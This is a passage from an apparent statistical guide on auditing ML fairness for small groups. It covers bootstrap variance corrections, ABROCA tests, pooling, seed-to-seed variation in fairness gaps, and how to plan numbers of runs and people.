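The correction stops working inside a bootstrap. The observed accuracies already contain sampling error, and drawing people again from the same data adds a second layer. Subtracting one layer leaves the other in place, so the whole interval sits too high. Lum and colleagues worked out the sampling variance of a resampled score as

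2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

which is nearly twice the usual p(1 − p)/n. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the average of this larger quantity from the variance in each bootstrap sample. They then checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance.

| 100 simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
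| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model was equally accurate for every group, the uncorrected interval never contained the true value. More bootstrap samples would not have helped, because the interval estimated the wrong quantity.

Lum and colleagues then used the Adult data set, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to study fairness. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it correctly classified 87.3% of the rest. They compared five racial groups, eight age bands and the 40 combinations of race and age. White people made up 86% of the test set, while American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% and people over 85 just 0.1%, or about 15 people.

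The correction mattered most for the true positive rate. The uncorrected intervals for the variance across races and across age bands lay above zero, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. The uncorrected result is not strong evidence of disparity, because an uncorrected variance is positive whenever the observed rates differ at all, and its interval would almost certainly have excluded zero even without a real disparity. The corrected result does not establish equal treatment either, since it is consistent with both no disparity and some disparity.

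The double correction is unreliable for the smallest groups. It estimates each standard error from the observed rate, and in a group of one person that rate is always 0% or 100%, so the estimated error is zero and the method subtracts nothing. Many combinations of race and age band in the Adult data contain only one person. The simulations also tested only two true levels of disparity, none and enormous, whereas most audits fall somewhere in between.

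### Student models and the area between ROC curves

Education researchers have studied these problems because they often compare a few dozen students from one group with hundreds from another. In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) simulated classifiers that made errors at the same rate in a small group and in everyone else, repeating each setting 100 times. In one setting with 1,000 students, 30% had the outcome of interest and the error rate was 10%. When the small group had 10 members, the middle 90% of false-positive-rate gaps ran from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points.

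That range comes from the small denominators. In a group of ten students, about seven lack the outcome and can produce a false positive. If none of the seven do, the group's false positive rate is about 10 percentage points lower than that of the other students, and if two do, it is nearly 19 points higher. Choi and colleagues started at a group size of 10 because some studies use it as the minimum for including a group.

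They also analyzed real records of 3,630 university students, using a simple model to predict who would graduate. Among students who dropped out, the model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women and 61.6% of the men. The 95% interval for this 6.3-point gap, calculated with Newcombe's method, was −2.8 to +15.3 points. The interval is wide because only 30% of the students were in the test set and only those who dropped out count toward this rate, which leaves roughly 210 women and 210 men.

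Many models produce a score, and the user acts on scores above a chosen threshold. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Chance can produce lopsided AUC gaps. In another of Choi and colleagues' simulations, both groups had a true AUC of 0.9, but the small group had only ten members, one of whom had the outcome. The middle 90% of gaps ran from −0.34 to +0.12. The small group's AUC could rise by at most 0.1, to the maximum of 1, but could fall much further, so large chance gaps nearly always made the model look worse for the small group.

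Two groups can have equal AUCs but different ROC curves if the model works better for one group at strict thresholds and for the other at lenient ones. The Absolute Between-ROC Area (ABROCA) is the area between the two curves, regardless of which is on top. It is zero only when the curves coincide, which observed curves never quite do, so when there is no true difference, chance can only raise it. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this effect by simulating two groups of equal size, each with a true AUC of 0.8. Half of the simulated people had the outcome.

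| People in the test set | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 people, the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03, so a researcher who checked whether the range excluded zero would have concluded that a fair model was biased.

Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, looked for a standard distribution that could supply correct p-values. He simulated 5,000 ABROCA values without any true difference and compared them with the normal, t, F and Weibull distributions. None fitted. The Weibull came closest but went wrong in the tails, where significance tests need accuracy. Borchers therefore proposes a randomization test:

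1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the people in the test set and calculate it again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled results that exceed the real one.

The shuffled results contain the same upward bias as the real result, so the comparison is fair. The method also works for a largest-minus-smallest gap. In the invented data, shuffling would produce a largest gap of 3 points or more over two-thirds of the time. However, shuffling treats the groups as interchangeable in every respect, including how common the outcome is. Where outcome rates differ, the analyst can shuffle group labels separately among people with the outcome and people without it.

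A valid test can still have little power. In Borchers's study, tests on 1,000 people in two equal groups reached the customary 80% power only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with that power often required well over 2,000 people. When one group made up 90% of the test set, or when 90% of people had the same outcome, power stayed low at 2,000 people even for a difference of 0.1. Many studies that found no bias in a student model could not have detected moderate bias.

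### Nine diabetic patients

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) shows how these effects can combine. It uses records of 768 women of Pima heritage to compare a plain logistic regression with a small neural network trained to predict diabetes while making the patient's age group hard to recover from its internal representation. It measures fairness as the difference between the highest and lowest recall (true positive rate) among three age groups.

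The main test set had 154 patients. Only 13 were over 50, and 9 of those had diabetes, so each of these 9 patients accounted for 11 points of the group's recall.

| Age group | Diabetic patients | Found by logistic regression | Found by the debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 (62.5%) | 9 (56.3%) |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 (65.5%) | 19 (65.5%) |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 (55.6%) | 7 (77.8%) |
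| Largest gap | | 10.0 points | 21.5 points |

The debiased model found two more of the older patients and one fewer of the youngest, and the measured disparity more than doubled. Yata and colleagues attribute these changes to a few reclassified patients. If a model had the same true recall of 63% in all three age groups, the largest measured gap would still average about 21 points, because recall is calculated from only 16, 29 and 9 patients. The debiased model's gap is about that size, and the logistic regression's is smaller.

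Yata and colleagues repeated the procedure with five seeds, each of which also split the patients into training and test sets differently. The largest gap between groups averaged 32.8 points for logistic regression and 30.3 for the debiased model, with standard deviations above 27. Debiasing reduced the gap with three seeds, increased it with one and left it unchanged with one. The ranking of the groups was also unstable. Patients over 50 had the lowest recall under logistic regression in the main test set but the highest average recall over the five seeds, at 74%, compared with 45% for patients under 30.

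The paper concludes that debiasing can improve recall for underrepresented groups but does so inconsistently. The evidence that it can improve recall depends on just two patients. Over the five seeds, average recall for the over-50s was slightly lower with the debiased model (73.3%, against 74.4%). Repeated splitting revealed the instability but could not remove it, because the full data set has only 81 women over 50, including those without diabetes.

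### What to do with a small group

**Collecting more data** is the only remedy that adds information, provided that the new people belong to the small group. Halving the standard error of the gap between A and B would take about 530 people in group B instead of 100. According to Anglin, estimating a true rate of 0.90 to within 5 percentage points takes about 145 people in the denominator, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 560. Choi and colleagues warn that collecting more data on marginalized people can increase surveillance and reduce privacy. If the extra people come from a different clinic or school, the narrower interval also describes a different population, which readers may not notice.

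When more data can't be obtained, Choi and colleagues suggest bootstrapping. It can quantify the uncertainty but not reduce it, and the simple bootstrap is least reliable with samples this small.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts tend to leave out small groups or merge them into a mixed category such as "other". In the invented data, merging B and C creates a group of 150 people and cuts the standard error of the gap with A from 3.5 to 2.9 points. But the merged figure no longer measures the gap between A and either group. If the model's true accuracy were 4 points lower for B than for A and 8 points higher for C, the merged group would show no gap, because B has twice as many members as C.

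Dropping groups below a minimum size keeps wild estimates out of a report, but it also hides any sign that the model fails the people in those groups. Some fairness rules have a similar effect without setting a cut-off. One proposal multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data and requires the result to stay below a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that with a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points passes. The rule also discourages data collection. A gap of 70 points scores 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.014 when it makes up 2%, so a developer could fail the audit by recruiting more people from the group.

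Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting a minimum performance for every group and making uncertainty an explicit part of the test. Their "optimist" calls a model fair unless some group's performance is demonstrably below the minimum, while their "pessimist" calls it fair only if every group's performance is demonstrably above it. With a minimum accuracy of 85%, the invented model passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's, because the lower bounds for B and C are about 81% and 80%. The pessimist's test gives a developer whose model truly meets the minimum a reason to collect more data. Neither test measures the gap between groups, so a model can meet the minimum for every group while serving one much better than another.

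**Bayesian estimates for small groups.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before any data are seen, and updates it with the observed counts. The resulting credible interval keeps a sensible width even when all the answers are right. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares how often a model gives a favorable decision to a group and to everyone else. It uses the normal approximation if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions, and a Bayesian interval otherwise.

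One study compared a size-adaptive test with a fixed rule that flags gaps above 10 points. It used the Adult data and COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, with 20 random splits into training and test data. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule flagged a gap in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test never did. For one large Adult group, the fixed rule missed a gap that the size-adaptive test detected.

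That steadiness can hide a lack of power. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a result must be for their test to reject equality. If half of all people receive an unfavorable decision, a group of 10 needs at least 9 such decisions. If 90% do, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavorable decisions. The chance of 35 such decisions in a row at the general rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. At that rate, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a smaller group, however badly the model treats its members, so anyone reporting "no violation" should state whether the test could have detected one.

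The prior also matters more as the group gets smaller. The usual flat prior acts like adding one favorable and one unfavorable decision to the group's results. If a model selects none of the five people in a group, the estimated selection rate is 1/7, or 14%. If the general selection rate is 10%, the group would appear to be doing better than average.

**Partial pooling.** A partially pooled estimate borrows information from other groups by moving each group's score toward a common average. In the simplest version,

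pooled estimate = w × group's own score + (1 − w) × common average

w = τ²/(τ² + squared standard error)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups. A large group has a small standard error and keeps nearly all of its own score, while a small group moves much further. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* reports considerably more accurate estimates than separate calculations, with reliable results even for groups of fewer than 25. *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that a related method often gave small groups much narrower intervals and more accurate estimates.

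The same mechanism can shrink a real disparity. Suppose the common average is 90% and true accuracies usually differ by about 2 points from group to group. Group B's squared standard error is 11.3, so w is 4/(4 + 11.3), or 0.26, and the observed gap of 3 points becomes 0.8. If most groups have similar true scores, the pooled estimate is usually more accurate. But if the model's true accuracy is 10 points lower for group B, the pooled gap will average only 2.6 points. Pooling is most likely to hide disparities in small groups for which the model performs unusually badly, and audits are often meant to find those groups.

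More elaborate models have a similar weakness. For example, a model that adds separate effects for sex and age will smooth away a failure that occurs only among older women. Pooling also makes the groups' estimates correlated, as *Model-based metrics* points out, so an analyst can no longer get the variance of a gap by adding the two squared standard errors. Printing each group's raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers see how much of a small gap comes from the data and how much from the pooling.

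## How far gaps move on retraining, and how many runs and people to plan for

Small groups often have few members in the training data as well as in the test set, which makes a model's predictions about them less stable from one run to the next.

Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with a new seed and compared its decisions with the original's on four data sets. Between 3.4% and 8.0% of the decisions changed, or 1,587 to 2,594 per data set, whereas the mildest changes in computer arithmetic altered at most 31. Changed decisions move the gap unless they cancel out within each group.

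### Data order and under-represented groups

In the experiment where they traced most of the variation in the gap to the data order, Ganesh and colleagues also tracked each model's gap during training. Their main task was to predict high incomes from US census records. They measured the gap as the average of the absolute differences between women and men in the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Each model went through the training data 300 times, in a new order each time. Accuracy had settled by the 100th pass, but the gap kept changing from one pass to the next.

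When two runs used the same sequence of data orders but different initial weights, their gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared the initial weights but not the data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The corresponding correlations were 0.92 and 0.01 on a task with photographs, and 0.92 and 0.00 with a larger network. A dropout rate of 30% weakened the pattern, giving correlations of 0.80 and 0.13.

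Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to unstable predictions for under-represented groups. High-income women were the rarest category in the training data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once after the 100th pass was nearly twice that of any other category. The most recent training examples also had the most influence. When the team took a varied set of trained models and trained them further on the same sequence of examples, the models' gaps converged within a single pass. The team could also raise or lower one group's accuracy, with little effect on overall accuracy, by arranging the order of examples in the last pass. A developer who tries many seeds and publishes one could therefore report a smaller gap without having improved the method.

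Each later pass through the training data reshuffles it, as a new run does, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring the gap after many passes of one run instead of training many models. The gaps from 200 passes of one run had nearly the same distribution as those from 200 separate runs. A test for a difference between the two distributions gave a p-value of 0.712, which they misread as the probability that the distributions are the same. This shortcut can give a first estimate of training variance with little compute, but counting 200 passes as 200 independent runs would be pseudoreplication. The shortcut also doesn't work for models that see their training data only once.

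In image models, too, overall accuracy can stay stable while group accuracy varies. Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trained 65 models to classify the perceived gender of faces, varying the seed, the network design and the training settings. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%. Accuracy for Asian people, the smallest racial group, varied by 3.24 points, and the seed influenced it more than any other choice did. For older Asian people, accuracy ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the range of almost ten points may reflect a difference of five photographs.

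### Averaging 100,100 models

If the gap varies from model to model, its average over many models may be much smaller than the gap in any one of them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested this with COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants that researchers use to predict who will reoffend. They split the data into training and test sets in 100 different ways. For each split, they drew 1,001 new training sets by resampling and fitted a logistic regression to each, for 100,100 models in total.

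| Average over all models | Non-white defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Wrongly predicted not to reoffend | 18.5% | 20.7% |

Individual models were much less even. Across 1,010 random forests (models that combine many decision trees), the gap in wrong predictions of reoffending ranged from 10.0 points against non-white defendants to 3.8 points against white defendants. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the average of many unfair models with highly variable error rates is essentially fair, and that studies of a handful of models can't support claims about unfairness.

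The total error rates support the first conclusion, but the other two rows are harder to interpret. Cooper and colleagues define the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people who did not reoffend. In their results, however, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, so both are shares of everyone in the group. If half of the non-white defendants and 60% of the white defendants did not reoffend, the usual false positive rates would be about 30% and 21%, a gap of 9 points instead of 2.3.

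A court that adopts one of these models also gets that model's gap, not the average, and the model's predictions for some defendants are close to arbitrary. For nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS test set, the random forests split almost evenly between the two predictions. Cooper and colleagues propose letting 101 models vote and giving no prediction when they disagree too much. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the simplest version of this method lowered both groups' false positive rates, but the gap between them was 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 for single models in the same experiment.

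Their models differ in their training data as well as their random choices, so the spread may be wider than new seeds alone would produce. They also trained 1,001,000 random forests on a German credit data set with about 600 usable records, but even that many models could not make up for the small data set. The average error rate was 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men, but the women's rate still had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the 1,000 splits.

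### A speech model trained with six seeds

Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with the effect of a deliberate design choice. They used Granite-Speech-2B, in which a projector condenses the audio into a short sequence of tokens and a language model turns these into text. They tested five levels of compression, which reduced ten seconds of speech to between 168 and 63 tokens. Stronger compression gives the language model less detail, and they expected it to reduce accuracy most on the speech that the model already handled worst.

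Each run trained the projector and a small set of added weights in the language model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All runs started from the same published weights, so the seed changed only the data order and dropout. The team trained 14 models: all five compression levels with one seed, three of those levels with two more seeds, and the standard level with another three.

Their main measure was the normalized gap for ethnicity, which is the worst group's word error rate minus the best group's, all divided by the overall rate. They chose it before seeing any results, on the condition that its standard deviation across seeds was at least 1.5 times its standard deviation across compression levels. The ratio was 2.82, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 11.4.

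To compare the effects of seed and compression on equal terms, Ginjala and colleagues used nine runs, one for each combination of three seeds and three compression levels. If either factor affects the gap, the average gap at each of its three settings, taken across the other factor, will differ. The calculation splits the total variation among the nine gaps into parts attributed to the seed, to compression and to a remainder.

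| Groups compared | Measure | Share from compression | Share from seed | p-value for the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | normalized gap | 8.3% | 85.3% | 0.009 |
| Accent | normalized gap | 1.1% | 91.0% | 0.064 |
| Ethnicity | worst-to-best ratio | 40.6% | 53.2% | 0.073 |
| First language | worst-to-best ratio | 15.4% | 59.1% | 0.142 |
| Socioeconomic background | worst-to-best ratio | 28.0% | 46.3% | 0.095 |
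| Gender | normalized gap | 87.5% | 9.4% | 0.048 |
| Age | normalized gap | 90.8% | 4.9% | 0.272 |

The seed accounted for most of the variation in the ethnicity gap, but compression mattered far more for gender and age. The seed's share for ethnicity also depends on the measure, falling from 85% with the normalized gap to 53% with the ratio.

The published p-value of 0.009 is smaller than the team's shuffling test could produce from nine runs. The team shuffled the seed labels within each compression level 10,000 times and checked how unusual the real arrangement was. Nine runs allow only 36 distinct ways of matching the seeds across levels, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/36, or 0.028. The published value must come from more runs, perhaps the twelve in the larger seed experiment, or from a different calculation.

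The 4.68-point range in Black speakers' word error rate across the six seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the usual bootstrap interval for one run. This ratio understates the difference between training and sampling variation, because a 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, while the range of six values averages only about 2.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation from training was roughly four times that from sampling.

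All six runs looked normal on held-out audiobooks, where their error rates differed by only 0.04 points, but on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by 8.57 points. The seed with the best audiobook result had the worst Common Voice result, so the usual validation would not have caught the problem. Some of the spread in the gaps reflects overall accuracy more than unequal treatment. For accent, the worst-to-best ratio correlated at 0.94 with the overall error rate, and adjusting for that rate removed 96% of the ratio's variance across seeds. For the ethnicity gap, the correlation was 0.31 and the adjustment removed 19% of the variance.

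The seed mattered much less with 960 hours of more varied recordings. At 460 hours, the standard deviation across seeds was larger than the standard deviation across compression levels for 23 of 30 combinations of attribute and measure. At 960 hours, it was larger for only 6, and the ratio of the two standard deviations for the main measure fell from 2.82 to 1.08. But the spread across seeds grew by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours, so more data do not always reduce it. Training for three passes instead of one did not reduce it either.

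### Ginjala and colleagues' seed budget

The team used the spread across the six seeds to calculate how large a difference between two systems has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. If both systems have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the two systems perform equally well on average, that difference will fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, 95% of the time.

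| Measure at 460 hours | σ across seeds | Smallest difference between single runs that exceeds the spread | Seeds per system to detect a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, worst-to-best ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Gender, worst-to-best ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Accent, worst-to-best ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

Ginjala and colleagues warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because each σ comes from six runs. They call the 94 seeds "more than anyone will train" and do not offer them as a plan. The requirements also change with the amount of training data. With 960 hours, the threshold for the normalized gap falls slightly to 0.28, and the ethnicity ratio needs one seed instead of five. A team with another model or data set has to estimate its own σ.

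The smallest numbers in the last column are also too low, because the formula treats σ as known. A t-test that estimates σ from five runs per system would have about 70% power instead of the intended 80%. One run per system is not enough to estimate σ.

### How many people to plan for

A planning formula follows from the definition of power. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level is significant when the estimated gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimates scatter around the true gap, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For n observations with variance V each, the squared standard error is V/n, so

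n = 2.8² × V / gap² ≈ 7.85 × V / gap²

For a gap in accuracy between two groups of equal size, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), and n is the number of people in each group. Detecting the difference between 90% and 87% takes

7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 people per group

| True accuracies | Gap, points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10 | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 5 | 680 |
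| 90% and 87% | 3 | 1,770 |
| 90% and 88% | 2 | 3,840 |
| 90% and 89% | 1 | 14,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. If the metric is the true positive rate and 12% of each group are ill, including 1,770 ill people from each group requires testing almost 15,000 people per group.

The smallest gap the invented test set can detect with 80% power is about 10 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error of 3.5 points for groups A and B. It is closer to 12 points after allowing for the larger standard error that comes with lower accuracy in group B. The power to detect a true gap of 3 points is only about 14%. An estimated gap must be at least 6.9 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate that true gap by more than a factor of two. With group A fixed at 1,000 people, group B would need about 4,600 for 80% power to detect a 3-point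 gap.

Many real groups are too small for the comparisons researchers make with them. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two types of clinical model rank patients by risk in 156 subgroups. Only 57 subgroups were large enough for adequate power. The share was 75% for groups based on one attribute, 31% for combinations of two and zero for combinations of three. Ginjala and colleagues found a similar problem in their own earlier benchmark, where only 5 of 36 pairs of speech systems had intervals that excluded zero for accent, and none did for gender. On a collection with about 11 times as much labeled data, 47% to 78% of the pairs had intervals that excluded zero.

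The formula relies on the normal approximation, so small groups need more people than it gives. In one of Zhang and Chu's audits, a language model correctly flagged 11 of 43 Hispanic hospital cases and 200 of 1,731 white ones, a gap of 14 points. The p-value, corrected for multiple tests, was 0.030 with a test based on the normal approximation and 0.080 with Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation.

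### How many runs to plan for

The same formula works for runs if V is the variance of the gap from one run to the next. The five gaps between groups A and B have a variance of 1.8. To detect an average gap of one point on this test set, the formula gives 7.85 × 1.8 / 1² = 14.1, which rounds up to 15 runs. A t-test has to estimate the variance from the data, which adds one or two runs, so the team should plan for about 16 in total, not 16 for each group.

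| Average gap on this test set, points | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 59 |

Krishnamachari recommends setting the target to the smallest difference anyone would care about, and estimating the variance from a pilot of about ten seeds. Taking the target from the pilot is risky, because a pilot that happens to show a large gap will make the main study too small. Showing that a gap is negligible requires a different calculation.

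The number of runs needed also depends on what is recorded from each run. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared two kinds of learning agent in a simple grid world, training each with the same 30 seeds. Detecting a 10-point gap in their success rates would take 11 pairs of runs, but detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs that "acquired" the task, a yes-or-no verdict, would take 93. Replaying the same trained agents with new random choices reversed that verdict in 8 of 30 cases. An audit that reduces each run to "pass" or "fail" would lose information in a similar way, so it is better to record the size of the gap from every run.

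### Why a short pilot misleads

Three to five runs give a rough estimate of the average gap but a very poor one of its variance across runs. If the gaps are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution can be used to calculate how far the true standard deviation may be from the observed one.

| Runs in the pilot | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | Effect on the number of runs needed |
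|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 40 times |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 times |

The ranges in the last column are wider because the number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation. In the invented data, the observed standard deviation is 1.34 points, but the true one could plausibly be between 0.8 and 3.9. The number of runs needed for a one-point gap, estimated at 16, could therefore be anywhere from 7 to almost 120.

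Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied how this affects comparisons in reinforcement learning, where five seeds or fewer were then the norm. They ran the same program with two sets of five seeds on a simulated running task, compared the sets as if they came from different algorithms, and got a p-value of 0.031. A test at the 0.05 level should produce such an error 5% of the time, so they measured how often it happened. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random sets from them and tested for a difference. With five runs in each set, a t-test found one slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap about 10% of the time.

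A small pilot can lead a team to plan too few runs, because a standard deviation calculated from five values is on average about 6% too low and can easily be 40% too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a team with the correct standard deviation would plan for 17 seeds per algorithm. If its estimate were 40% too low, it would plan for 7 and probably miss the difference between the algorithms. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, more runs in the main study than the formula gives, and a stricter significance cut-off than 0.05.

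Many teams cannot do twenty pilot runs. A team that can do only five could plan with a standard deviation from the upper part of the interval instead of the observed one, or report the smallest gap its runs could have detected.

### Dividing a budget between runs and people

A claim about people in general requires enough people as well as enough runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's tests, maps correspond to people. To estimate the gap between the two agents with an interval of 5 points either side, 21 seeds are enough if the claim covers only the 64 maps tested, but 178 would be needed if it covers new maps. No number of seeds would give that precision for the simpler agent's average success rate on new maps.

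When repetition means asking a language model the same question again, every extra answer has its own cost. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code-writing models, derives the best number of answers per item as

√(variance within items × cost of preparing an item / (variance between items × cost of one answer))

In the earlier example for group B, the variance was 0.035 within people and 0.078 between them. If adding a person to the test set costs 100 times as much as collecting one more answer, about seven answers per person is best. If adding a person costs no more than one more answer, one answer per person is best. The formula assumes that answers vary independently, so it does not apply to training runs.

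A training run costs the same however many people the team later tests the model on. For the gap between groups A and B, the approximate formula is

squared standard error = 1.8/runs + 1,131/people in B + 0.9

in squared percentage points, where the 0.9 comes from the 1,000 people already in group A. The best division is the one at which an extra dollar spent on runs reduces the total as much as an extra dollar spent on people. This happens when

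people in B / runs = √(1,131/1.8 × cost of a run / cost of a person)

Suppose that a run costs $500 and each person in group B costs $20 to recruit and label. The formula then gives 125 people per run. With $20,000, the choices include:

| Runs | People in group B | Standard error of the gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 975 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 875 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 825 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 100 | 3.5 |

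The exact split between runs and people hardly matters from 5 to 20 runs. Putting nearly the whole budget into runs is by far the worst choice. A single run looks almost as good as 20 in the table, but the team could not estimate training variance from it. The formula probably overstates the value of extra runs slightly, because the 1.8 comes from a test set with only 100 people in group B, and more of the changes in individual results would cancel out in a larger group.

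Even with the best division, the team can detect only gaps of about 4.5 points or more with 80% power. Detecting a 3-point gap for people in general would cost more than $90,000 at these prices, because group B would need at least 4,600 people. If the team limits its claim to the 1,100 people it has already tested, five runs are enough, at a cost of $2,500.

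## Comparing two groups with a t-test

A t-test is the usual way to check whether two groups' average scores differ across runs. The three common versions calculate the standard error differently and use different degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information went into estimating the spread. With fewer degrees of freedom, the same t gives a larger p-value. When the observations are training runs, the sample size in every formula is the number of runs, so the result applies to retraining the model and evaluating it on the same test set, not to people outside that set.

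### Student's, Welch's and the paired t-test

Student's t-test compares two independent samples and assumes that both come from populations with the same variance. It averages the two observed variances, s₁² and s₂², giving more weight to the larger sample:

s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s²/n₁ + s²/n₂), with n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom

Welch's t-test also needs independent samples, but it keeps the two variances separate:

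t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

degrees of freedom = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / ((s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1))

The paired t-test starts from matched observations and uses only the n differences between them:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

In the invented data, the variance of accuracy across the five runs is 0.1 squared percentage points for group A and 2.5 for group B. Welch's standard error is √(0.1/5 + 2.5/5), or 0.72 points, and t is 3.0/0.72, or 4.16. The degrees of freedom are 0.52²/(0.02²/4 + 0.5²/4), or about 4.3. The paired test, calculated earlier over seeds, has a standard error of 0.6 points and a t of 5.0.

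| Test | Standard error, points | t | Degrees of freedom | p-value | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | 0.72 | 4.16 | 8 | 0.003 | 1.3 to 4.7 |
| Welch's | 0.72 | 4.16 | 4.3 | 0.012 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Paired | 0.60 | 5.0 | 4 | 0.0075 | 1.3 to 4.7 |

Student's and Welch's tests give the same t because both groups have five scores. Student's p-value is smaller only because the test uses eight degrees of freedom, four from each group. But group A contributes just 4% of the squared standard error, so the result depends almost entirely on how well five scores estimate group B's spread. Welch's test therefore uses 4.3 degrees of freedom, barely more than the four from group B alone.

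Wang recommends Welch's test as the default for comparing two groups' means, such as their average waiting times or the average severity of the errors they experience. That advice suits comparisons between separate sets of people. Repeated runs differ because one model produces both groups' scores in each run.

### Why scores from the same run are paired

A good seed may produce a model that is better for everyone, and a bad one may hurt both groups. The variance of the gap depends on how the two scores move together:

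variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the scores rise and fall together. In the invented data it is 0.4, for a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the gap is therefore 0.1 + 2.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, which matches the variance calculated directly from the five gaps.

Researchers who compare two training methods often pair runs that use the same seed. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026), a study of hand detectors, explains that the noise from the seed is then common to both runs and cancels out in the difference. But detectors trained on different data are different models, so the seed may affect them differently. The case for pairing is stronger when two groups are scored in one run, because they share the whole model. Even then, pairing cancels only changes that move both scores in the same direction.

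The two groups' scores can also move in opposite directions, as when a new data order shifted errors from one group to another in Ganesh and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the invented runs had produced the same ten scores, but with group B's in the order 87, 86, 89, 85 and 88. The gaps would be 3.0, 4.4, 0.8, 5.2 and 1.6 points. Their mean would still be 3.0, but their standard deviation would change to 1.84.

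| How the two groups' scores move | Correlation | Standard error, points | Paired t | Paired p-value | Welch's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, as in the data | 0.8 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 0.0075 | 0.012 |
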